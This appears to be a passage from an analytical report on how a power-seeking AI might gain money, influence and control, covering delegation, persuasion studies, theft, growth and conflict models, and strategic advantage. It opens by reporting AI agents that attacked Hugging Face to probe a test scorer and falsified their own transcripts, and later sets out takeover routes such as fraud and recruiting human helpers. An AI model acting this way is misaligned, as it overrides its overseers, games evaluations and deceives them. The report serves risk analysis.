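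Much of this effort rested on a false belief about how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they thought the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built that check. The group never corrected the belief, and it was partly why hundreds of agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

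The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have found the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents using the board were taking part in the attack. Some of the 500 that did not join had probably stopped running or not yet arrived, so they should not all be counted as refusing.

The group was also short-lived. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. The agents used OpenAI's compute and had none of their own to move to.

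The board left investigators a detailed record, which supports the point that communication among AIs can expose them. But the record is not completely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable.

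### The comparison with corporations

Like the AI systems people worry about, a large company pursues goals, seeks power and can do things far beyond any individual. Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument for AI risk and finds that most of it still seems to work. It is hard to give a company exactly the goals we want, and one that cares only about revenue may do harm once it has enough influence. Yet corporations have not taken over the world, and most people regard the problems they cause as manageable, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

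One objection is that corporations consist of humans, who can refuse orders, leak documents, strike or resign, and the law can send them to prison. Corporations may also be less clever than a superhuman AI, and less coherent because their staff have aims of their own. Grace anticipates these objections and answers that if these differences keep us safe from corporations, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention them and show that AI lacks the same restraints.

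History suggests that human staff are a restraint, though sometimes a late one. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian. Its power depended on soldiers who could turn against it and on a British government stronger than itself. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the government took over its territories.

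Copies of an AI could remove much of the first restraint. They might not resign, leak or strike, and if they did share a goal, they would be more coherent than any company. The second restraint would remain for as long as governments were stronger than the AI. A large population of copies might also not be outnumbered as companies are. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about 2.1 million staff, less than 0.1% of the world's workers.

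Most companies that use AI will employ people alongside AI copies for some time, and those people can still refuse harmful orders. How much protection they give depends on their jobs, and a guard who can cut the power to a data centre gives more than a thousand marketing employees. Developers could also train the copies to refuse harmful orders and report them. But copies trained in the same way will tend to fail in the same way, so if one can be persuaded to stay silent, the others probably can too.

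## Resources an AI could get without earning them

People may give an AI control of money and property, or a position of authority, because it is useful to them. They may also give it money and help because it has persuaded them to, or it might steal what it needs. The sceptical argument assumes instead that an AI has to get money, property and position by the routes that humans use.

### Handing over control

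An owned AI controls something from the day its owner puts it to work. If it runs a warehouse, it decides what the warehouse orders, even though it owns none of the stock. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that superhuman AI will come to run power grids and financial systems in this way, because people will gladly hand over control. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of such systems. The essay gives one writer's views and doesn't speak for the whole institute.)

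In 2016, Google used an AI from DeepMind to manage the cooling of its servers, which cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. People soon come to expect savings like this, and engineers design the next system around them. Developers let their models write and run code, and customers connect the models to whatever tools and databases they have, although safety researchers used to debate how strictly developers would isolate an advanced AI from the outside world. Customers also tend to choose the best AI they can afford. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be the best one available, so it would probably already be running much of the economy.

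The essay then describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. At one, a team studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI reliably trades better than people, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Suppose a trade earns $100 on average, and the careful firm has time for 50 a day while its rival makes 1,000. Understanding what its AI is doing therefore costs the careful firm $95,000 a day, which its investors will notice.

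This comparison leaves out precautions that don't slow trading much. A firm can cap the size of each trade, check a small sample and stop automatically when losses reach a limit. The comparison also leaves out the cost of failure. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Competition probably favours firms that let AI act freely within limits over firms with no limits. But such limits are designed to catch sudden losses, and would be much less likely to catch an AI that traded well and, over several years, slightly favoured companies that would be useful to it.

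### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI were trying to take it. In its account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumers, who live mostly on their pay, do about 70% of the spending. A government that taxes its citizens' work also has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

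AI that replaced human labour would weaken all of these links. Businesses would have less reason to make what people want, because people would have less to spend. Strikes would achieve little. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens' support. Each loss would also make the others harder to reverse, since companies that had grown rich from AI could pay to influence laws and public opinion.

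In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans direct 99% of spending at first, and that their spending grows by 3% a year while AI-directed spending grows by 20%. After 30 years, AI directs half of the total. After 50 years, humans direct less than 5%, although they spend more than four times as much as they did at the start. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

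People can lose power in this way without any one AI gaining much. Some of the power may go to the humans who own the AI, and the rest may be divided among many systems with different instructions. An owned AI that seeks power could still gain some if people can't oversee its work closely, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, extensive and complex for close oversight.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because people losing their jobs over several decades still have votes and plenty of time to use them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who resist the pressure to use AI will lose out to those who give in to it. That seems right for a company in a competitive market but is less convincing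 for a large country, which can tax or restrict AI within its borders, although it might then fall behind its rivals.

### How much people delegated in 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond trials to wider use, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

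These figures measure how widely organisations use agents, not how much authority the agents have. The survey counts any AI system that can plan and carry out several steps of a task by itself, so an agent that sorts customers' emails counts the same as one that chooses suppliers. An organisation is among the 40% if it is scaling agents in even one part of its business. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling them in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

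Nearly a third of respondents to the survey also said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because AI coding agents could build it instead. This may matter more for dependence on AI, because an organisation that runs on programs its AI wrote may find it harder to manage without that AI later.

Anthropic has delegated much more than a typical company. According to Mint, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" is AL4 on Anthropic's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At that level, the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, where AL3 means the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, where the AI would also find the problem and put its solution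 into use without a human.

Anthropic measured this itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. An AI company is also an unusually keen and skilled user of AI. But even if the true figure is half as large, one organisation went from delegating almost none of this work to delegating a substantial part of it in six months. The slow spread of AI through the economy that Narayanan expects is therefore a poor guide to how fast a particular organisation can hand over work. Research on the next AI model is also one of the areas where a power-seeking AI would most want influence.

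### Whether people could take control back

Delegation spares an AI the need for money and legal standing, but only for as long as its owner wants the arrangement to continue.

MIRI's essay gives two reasons to expect people to leave AI in place. The first is that removing it would do harm. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, a manager who proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more people die each week. The second is that people would have to agree to remove it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. A shutdown of AI would last longer, cost more and involve many countries, some of which would doubt that there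 was any danger. According to the essay, people could physically shut AI down, but we have no good reason to expect them to do it in time.

The argument is much stronger for AI in general than for any particular AI. The essay mentions that AI makes it cheaper to switch systems, because it can convert old data and rebuild old software. A hospital that stopped trusting its AI could buy a competitor's. If the competitor's AI saved 190 patients a week, switching would lead to 10 more deaths a week instead of 100, which is still terrible but much easier to justify. The AI would be safe from replacement only if its competitors had the same faults or were cooperating with it.

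Companies have withdrawn AI that people depended on. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protests delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, though, one company could make the decision alone, and nobody relied on the AI for electricity.

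People might also delegate less because, as Grace argues, an employer has reason to avoid an AI whose values nobody can check. That reason is stronger when the AI could do more damage. Suppose a company saves $200,000 a year by letting an AI approve its payments, and would lose $10 million if the AI betrayed it. Delegating makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of betrayal is below 2% a year. If a betrayal would cost only $100,000, the company would come out ahead even if one happened every year. Distrust should therefore do most to keep AI out of positions where it could cause a lot of damage, which are positions a power-seeking AI would particularly want.

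However, the company counts only its own losses. Suppose the chance of betrayal is 1% a year, and a betrayal would cost other people $1 billion. On average, the company still gains $100,000 a year by delegating, while other people lose a total of $10 million. To prevent this, a regulator or an insurer would have to distrust the AI on their behalf.

Grace also points out that an AI competes for a job with people who have their own AI tools. A tool that only answers questions may provide most of the benefit of full delegation, especially for large, rare decisions, where the time spent consulting it hardly matters. If the remaining advantage is small, a society can cheaply offset it by subsidising human involvement. This reply gets weaker as AI improves, because a person who relies on a tool far more capable than they are may end up just approving its recommendations.

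Carlsmith expects some early failures to lead to wider corrections, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He notes that countries like the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. But he thinks relying on early warnings would be too optimistic. A system that developers penalise for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems could then cause fewer visible failures without being any safer, so people would delegate more to them.

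### Persuasion and gifts

An AI could also ask people for money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

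| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost.

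The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the result is stronger evidence that speed and volume help persuade people than that the AI understood them deeply, though a superhuman AI might have both that speed and a deep understanding of people.

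In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

This result doesn't show that an AI could support itself on donations. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, or roughly £2 for a ten-minute conversation that raised an extra 21 pence. At that rate, raising £100,000 would take about 470,000 conversations, and few strangers would talk to a fundraiser for ten minutes without being paid. The money also went to a famous charity rather than to an unknown AI. The canvassers had to work in text, and people may respond differently face to face or when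 giving a large amount.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that needed lasting support would probably have to keep talking to its supporters. This would take few resources, but nobody has tested whether the effect lasts or grows when the conversations continue.

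A few rich donors might give an AI more than thousands of small ones. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI that posted on social media. At the cloud prices used earlier, $50,000 would pay for about four instances for a year. But Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after its money, so a human controlled even a gift that was sincerely meant for the AI.

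### Human helpers

For an unowned AI, one committed helper could be more useful than the $50,000. The helper can do things the AI can't legally or physically do itself, such as signing a lease, opening a bank account, serving as the responsible person for a company or plugging in a server. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might get people to work for it. Many of these people wouldn't need to know they were working for an AI, since an electrician hired by email rarely meets the company's owner.

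Some people will help an AI without pay. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. He said it had asked for a lawyer and he had invited one to his home to talk to it. Google dismissed him soon afterwards. LaMDA was far less capable than the models of 2026, and there is little reason to think it had a plan. A system that deliberately looked for sympathetic people would presumably find more of them.

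Looking for helpers is risky, though. Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly help an AI that had no owner, and one in 1,000 would report it. If it asked a million people, about ten would help and about 1,000 would report it. To do better, it would have to approach only people who were unusually likely to agree, or hide what it was. Helpers it had deceived might leave or go to the police once they found out.

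Large projects also need more people than an AI is likely to win over by persuasion. A full-time worker at $25 an hour costs about $50,000 a year, so 1,000 factory workers would cost about $50 million a year. An AI would need that money, or an owner who had already put it in charge of a factory. Human helpers therefore make up for an AI's lack of legal standing much better than for its lack of money. They also work at human speed, and each gains some power over the AI, as described earlier.

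### Theft

Carlsmith lists stealing among the ways an AI might gain resources. The table shows the main ones and the conditions he thinks they depend on.

| Resource | Ways to get it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Stealing, investing, selling goods and services, influencing rich people | The AI's starting position, its abilities and its competitors |
| Compute | Hacking, renting, buying, manufacturing | Demand for chips, and the time and billions of dollars a chip factory takes |
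| Automated equipment | Taking control of factories, laboratories or vehicles | How much of it runs without people by then |
| Social influence | Shaping public debate, lobbying, supporting particular politicians or companies | Opposition from people and from other AIs |

Carlsmith calls any such list speculative and says it is far from trivial for an AI that seeks power to get it. Being good at breaking into computers doesn't guarantee success, because success depends on how good the defences are at the time, and the defenders will have AI too. Secrecy gets harder as an AI's plans grow, since factories and laboratories are difficult to hide. He adds that an AI that seeks power may not be willing to use every method. For example, training might stop it from directly harming people without removing its interest in power.

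In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR estimated that a population of unowned AIs would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if it captured 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud against businesses. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large.

The estimate depends heavily on the 5%, which METR assumed for illustration. Businesses and individuals reported about $2.9 billion in losses from this kind of fraud to the FBI in 2023. Five percent of that is about $145 million, so reaching hundreds of millions requires counting losses abroad or unreported losses. With an income of $200 million a year, an AI could rent about as much compute as the 1% of Colossus 2 considered earlier, enough to run roughly 16,000 instances. That is about half the number of agents working on Anthropic's main platform in August 2026. That many instances would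 make a serious criminal organisation, but one far smaller than the populations in Karnofsky's argument.

Evidence since 2024 supports parts of METR's account. The persuasion experiments make it more plausible that AI could deceive people on a large scale, and the tests of freelance work suggest that an unowned AI would so far have struggled to earn money honestly. In 2026, agents at leading AI companies took actions nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' systems. But their developers paid for the compute they used, so the incidents are better evidence that AI may ignore limits than that it could support itself by theft.

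Theft lets an AI avoid finding clients and competing on price, but the AI still has to spend the money somewhere. Stolen money in a bank is easy to freeze, and the owner of stolen compute can disconnect it after noticing the theft. Unlike useful work, theft also gives victims, banks and the police a reason to look for the AI.

The risk of discovery adds up if any one theft can expose the whole population of AIs. Suppose each theft brings in $100,000 and has a 2% chance of exposing them all. The AIs could expect to take about $5 million before someone found them. Reaching $200 million would take 2,000 thefts, and the chance of getting through all of them undiscovered is practically zero. But if each discovery exposes only the few instances involved, the others can replace them and carry on. To stop the thefts, investigators would then have to connect them to one another as well as solve each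 one.

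## Whether a small stake can grow into control

An AI that has earned or stolen its first million dollars can invest it. If its wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's, it will eventually own more than the rest of the world combined, however little it started with. How worrying this is depends on how long it would take and whether the growth could last.

### A race between growth rates

If the AI's wealth A grows at a rate g each year, and everyone else's wealth W grows at a rate r, the AI draws level after

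ln(W/A) / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + r))

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far behind the AI starts, and the bottom measures how quickly it catches up.

The table sets W at $500 trillion, a reasonable round number. UBS and Credit Suisse put the world's private wealth at $454 trillion at the end of 2022. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), personal wealth then grew by 4.2% in 2023, 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025, which would bring the total to nearly $550 trillion. The table sets r at 4%, close to the growth in 2023 and 2024. It uses two rates for g, 66% (the Medallion fund's average return before fees) and tenfold growth every year.

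| Starting wealth | At 66% a year | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 43 years | 9 years |
| $100 billion | 18 years | 4 years |

An AI could start with $100 billion only if someone had already put it in charge of a very large company's assets.

The exact value of W hardly matters, since using $550 trillion adds less than three months to the 43 years. An r of 10.8% adds between six and seven years, but only a few months to the time needed at the tenfold rate. The AI's own growth rate matters far more than W or r.

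The AI would be influential long before its wealth matched W. The world's billionaires held $15.8 trillion in 2025, or about 3% of W, according to Zawya's *UBS Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025*. Starting from $100 billion, an AI would reach that share in about 11 years if its wealth grew 66% a year, or in a little over two years if it grew tenfold a year. Billionaires don't control the world with their 3%, but they also don't act as a single owner, as the AI would.

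Some companies' sales have grown nearly tenfold in a year. Press reports put Anthropic's run rate, meaning its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and about $9 billion at the end. But revenue doesn't measure wealth, because a company can spend more than it earns, as Anthropic did. The company's valuation by investors is a better measure, though that wealth belongs to the shareholders and not to Claude. The valuation rose about sixfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, partly because investors had put in tens of billions of dollars of new money.

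### Why the growth would slow

The formula assumes that growth never slows, which gives absurd results at the tenfold rate. An AI that started with $1 million would have $100 trillion after eight years. In the ninth year, it would need to gain another $900 trillion, about eight times what the world produces in a year.

Growth would slow well before that, because every way of making money can absorb only a limited amount of capital. Suppose the AI grows at 66% a year until it has $10 billion, about the size at which Renaissance held the Medallion fund, and at 10% a year after that. It would need about 224 years in total to draw level, instead of 43. If it grew at the tenfold rate at first, it would reach $10 billion in only four years but would still need about 200 years in total. Whether an AI could ever own most of the world therefore depends much more on how fast it can grow once it is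 rich than on how fast it grows at the start.

Rivals would also copy whatever worked. If copying made everyone else's wealth grow by 60% a year, an AI that started with $1 million and grew it by 66% a year would need more than 500 years to catch up.

People would respond too, by taxing the AI, suing it or seizing what it owns. If they had a 5% chance each year of noticing the AI and confiscating everything, it would have about an 11% chance of keeping its wealth for 43 years but a 63% chance of keeping it for nine. The real yearly chance of confiscation would probably rise as the AI got richer and easier to notice. Faster growth is more dangerous partly because it gives people fewer years to notice.

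An AI might also spend its money fighting for what others have instead of making more. The formula leaves this out, but economists have modeled it.

### When the poorer side gains

Grace doubted the theory that whoever has more control now will have an even greater share of it later. Her doubt finds some support in *The Paradox of Power*, where the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued that the poorer side in a struggle often gains on the richer one. The poorer side has more to gain from fighting than from working, so it puts a larger share of its resources into the fight.

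Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a version of his model. Two sides each divide their resources between weapons and useful production, and then fight over everything that both have produced. If they have G₁ and G₂ weapons, the first side wins with probability

G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

where m measures how decisive an advantage in weapons is. A side with one weapon against nine has a 25% chance of winning if m is 0.5, a 10% chance if m is 1, and about a 1% chance if m is 2.

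When the sides are equally productive and not too unequal in wealth, each spends m/(m + 1) of the two sides' average resources on weapons. With an m of 1 and resources of 100 and 40, the average is 70, so each side spends 35. That leaves 70 units of output to fight over. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 35. The poorer side started with 29% of the total and now expects half of what remains. But both sides expect to end up with less than they had, and the richer one loses nearly two-thirds.

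This equality requires the poorer side to start with more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side has, which is a third when m is 1. An unowned AI would have far less. If one side has 1 unit and the other has 100, the same equations show the poorer side spending everything on weapons and the richer side spending about 9 units. The poorer side has about a 10% chance of winning everything, although it started with 1% of the total. The richer side could arm more heavily, but it would lose more in production than it gained in safety.

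The model describes anarchy, in which no police or courts protect anyone's property and a rich side without weapons would lose everything to an opponent with a single gun. Under those conditions, a small stake would be very useful to an AI that was willing to fight. But most humans live in countries with police and an army, which an AI would have to defeat or avoid before it could take anything large. Nobody has a good value for m either, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from real conflicts.

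The result also depends on the shape of the function. In another common version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' weapons, not their ratio. A side with one weapon against ten then has the same low chance as a side with 101 against 110, whereas in the ratio version with an m of 1 the chances are 9% and 48%. In the difference version, a weak side gains little by arming slightly more if it remains far behind.

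*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) describes how an early lead can last. When one player outmatches the others, the others have little reason to compete, and they can't catch up because building power faster takes disproportionately more resources. Closely matched players have good reason to keep building power, so none gets far ahead. If this is right, people's large head start protects them well, but an AI that somehow got far ahead would be equally hard to catch.

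Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that being better at useful work can make a side weaker in a fight. If one side is four times as productive as the other and m is 1, the less productive side buys twice as many weapons and wins two-thirds of the time, because it gives up less by not working. A superhuman AI would presumably be the more productive side, so this favours humans. But the model assumes that both sides get the same number of weapons from the same resources, and an AI that was better at everything would also be better at making weapons. *The paradox of power revisited* finds that being less productive is an advantage in conflicts within a group but not between groups, since a more productive group can more easily gather resources for a war. So humans have more reason to worry if AIs act as a separate group.

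### An AI that has to buy its power

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks when an AI that starts with no power would take everything. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, an example Gans takes from Bostrom. In his imaginary economy, people are ranked by strength, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts at the bottom with nothing. It can use resources to become stronger, but each further increase in strength takes more resources than the last.

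The AI takes everything if overtaking each person in strength brings in more than it costs. Suppose there are 100 people with $10 each. If passing the first costs the AI 5 cents, the second 10 cents, and so on, the hundredth costs $5 and the AI robs them all. If the costs are four times as high, passing the fiftieth person costs $10, and the AI stops there because going further would lose money. It has then taken $500 and spent $255 of it on becoming stronger.

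The AI also has to be able to carry out each step using only the resources it has already taken, and the first step has to require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose an AI would get its first resources through persuasion or trade.

A small stake can therefore grow into control if each victory gives the AI the resources to win the next. But Gans assumes that the weaker people can't join forces. In the example, after the AI has robbed 49 people, the other 51 still face it one at a time. Real people form states and alliances largely to avoid being picked off this way, and a group that pools its strength can be much harder to rob than its strongest member.

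Gans's main argument is that an AI might refuse to pursue power even if it could gain from it. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. If an AI designed to make paperclips switched on such an AI, the new AI would soon be stronger and would have different goals. It would take the paperclip AI's resources, and paperclip production would stop. The paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch it on, for the same reason that people hesitate to switch on a powerful AI they can't control. It would still build AIs that do research, because they would have no power to take its resources. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get its resources through voluntary trade, which would leave people no worse off.

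Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI designed a helper whose only goal was to hand over the resources it gathers, the helper would keep itself running and keep gathering power, because it could never be quite sure it had finished. This would use up resources that the paperclip AI could otherwise turn into paperclips.

The weakest step in Gans's argument, as he acknowledges, is the assumption that an AI has to build a different AI to improve. An AI that could make itself more capable while keeping its goals would do so without creating a rival, and it might then take everything. Gans says he can't settle in the paper whether this is possible. Copies of the same model could also do some of the work, if they really shared its goals.

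The argument also works only if the paperclip AI is nearly certain that it would lose control of a power-seeking helper. Suppose it can safely make a million paperclips alone, but would make a billion if it built the helper and kept control of it, and none if it lost control. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average would build the helper if it had more than a 0.1% chance of keeping control. It would be even more willing if people were about to switch it off, since it would then have little to lose.

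### Why a stronger AI might still leave people productive

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) asks whether an AI would do better by leaving people something, even if it were far stronger than they are, able to control any AIs it created, and indifferent to human welfare. He considers four situations in which people make zinc and the AI wants it.

In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. If putting up with a theft would be worse for them than punishing it, the AI expects to be punished, so it buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

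In the second, punishment no longer works, but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's area, so an AI that takes too much drives them away. In the third, they have nowhere to go, but they will produce less in future if the AI leaves them nothing. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has a reason to tax his subjects moderately because he profits from their prosperity.

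The same condition applies in both cases. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year if it takes only a moderate share. Let δ be how much the AI values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. It takes the moderate share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can either tax people $40 every year (T), or rob them of $100 now (S) and collect only $10 in each later year (s). Taxing is worth at least as much to the AI as robbing if it values next year's dollar at two-thirds of a dollar today or more (δ ≥ 2/3). It would therefore tax people if it valued that dollar at 70 cents, but rob them if it valued it at 60 cents.

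Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But the growth race gives it a reason to hurry. If it can grow its wealth by 66% a year, a dollar next year is worth only about 60 cents today, because 60 cents invested now would grow to a dollar. At the tenfold rate, it is worth 10 cents. An AI growing fast enough to catch up with humanity would therefore have good reason to take what it could immediately. This reason would weaken as its growth slowed, but the AI might already have taken everything by then.

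In the fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then protect themselves by making no more zinc than they need, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will do this if it is patient enough to wait for delivery and gains sufficiently more from trading with people than from ignoring them. This assumes that it can't force people to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and productive.

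He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed, could backfire if those AIs became powerful.

All of this depends on the AI wanting something that people make. Thompson argues that it would, even if it were better than people at every task, because its time would be worth more on other tasks. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, implies that people would have something to sell, but not that they would earn enough to live on. If a person uses land and energy to make $50 of zinc a day, and the AI could use them to make $80 of other goods, the AI gains $30 a day by taking the land and energy.

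Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but an AI that wants nothing people own seems to have no use for their money.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that patience may also make war more attractive, because a victory can improve a side's position for many years. To take invented numbers, suppose two equally strong sides split 100 units a year equally, but each spends 20 on weapons to make sure the other keeps the agreement, which leaves each with 30. A war would leave both with nothing this year, but the winner would have all 100 every year afterwards and no longer need weapons. Each side then expects an average of 50 a year from next year on, so it prefers war if δ is above 0.6.

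This doesn't contradict Thompson's result, because his AI has already won and has no opponent to arm against. A patient AI might therefore be more willing to fight people while they could still threaten it, but treat them fairly well once it was secure. Even in Thompson's better cases, once people can no longer punish the AI, they keep some of their wealth only because the AI finds that useful. His argument gives reasons to expect a limit on the harm the AI would do, but not on its power.

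### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that one project would probably get such a lead if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, because the next project would probably still be months behind.

The faster AI improves, the more a lead in time is worth. A project six months ahead of its closest rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Carlsmith makes this point, and adds that rapid progress gives everyone else less time to gain experience with failures and correct them.

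An AI's strength depends on its resources as well as its capability, and multiplying the two gives a very crude measure of it. Suppose an AI has 1% of the world's compute and a six-month lead. If capability doubles every year, its strength is 1.4, compared with 99 for everyone else together. If capability doubles every month, its strength is 64, and a seven-month lead would raise that to 128, putting it ahead. So a small stake could be enough if progress were extremely fast, but if capability doubled only once a year, even a lead of several years would not make up for having so little compute.

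The main objection is that rivals would shrink any lead, within months if Lee is right. Carlsmith points out that people would also have AI to help them detect and resist an attack, including tools with no goals of their own and AIs trained for narrow tasks. An AI could outperform the best individuals and still lose to the best organisations using AI they could trust.

This defence has weaknesses. Making an AI trustworthy may take extra time or make it less capable, so careful defenders could fall behind careless ones. The defenders' AIs may have the same faults as the attacker, or may prefer to cooperate with it. Carlsmith adds that humanity could lose control without any single AI coming to dominate. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world, even though no single human institution rules it. Rivalry that limits any one AI's lead over the others does little to limit the lead they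 might together have over people.

Even a large lead may not be enough, or its owner may be unwilling to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, a war would have been terribly destructive, and many Americans would have thought an unprovoked attack was wrong. An AI would also face practical difficulties, but it might not share the moral objections.

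### Destroying without owning

Limits on an AI's wealth may do little to reduce the harm it can cause, because destroying or disabling something can cost far less than buying it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost between $400,000 and $500,000 to plan and carry out, according to the US commission that investigated them. They killed nearly 3,000 people and did tens of billions of dollars in damage. In 2017, malicious software that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

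An AI that could never own more than $10 million would lose any race to grow its wealth, but it would still have at least twenty times what the September 11 attackers spent. What it could do with the money would depend mostly on its skill and access. This is probably the best reply to the argument that money, law and time make a superhuman AI safe. The limits on wealth described so far mostly constrain an AI that tries to own or run things, and much less one that only tries to stop others from using them.

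But destruction doesn't usually bring control. Neither of those attacks gave the attackers power over the countries they damaged. In the growth race, destroying 99% of everyone else's wealth would cut the 43 years only to 33, even if the AI's investments somehow kept growing at 66% a year in a ruined economy. And as long as people maintain its computers, an AI that wants to keep existing has a strong reason not to destroy their society.

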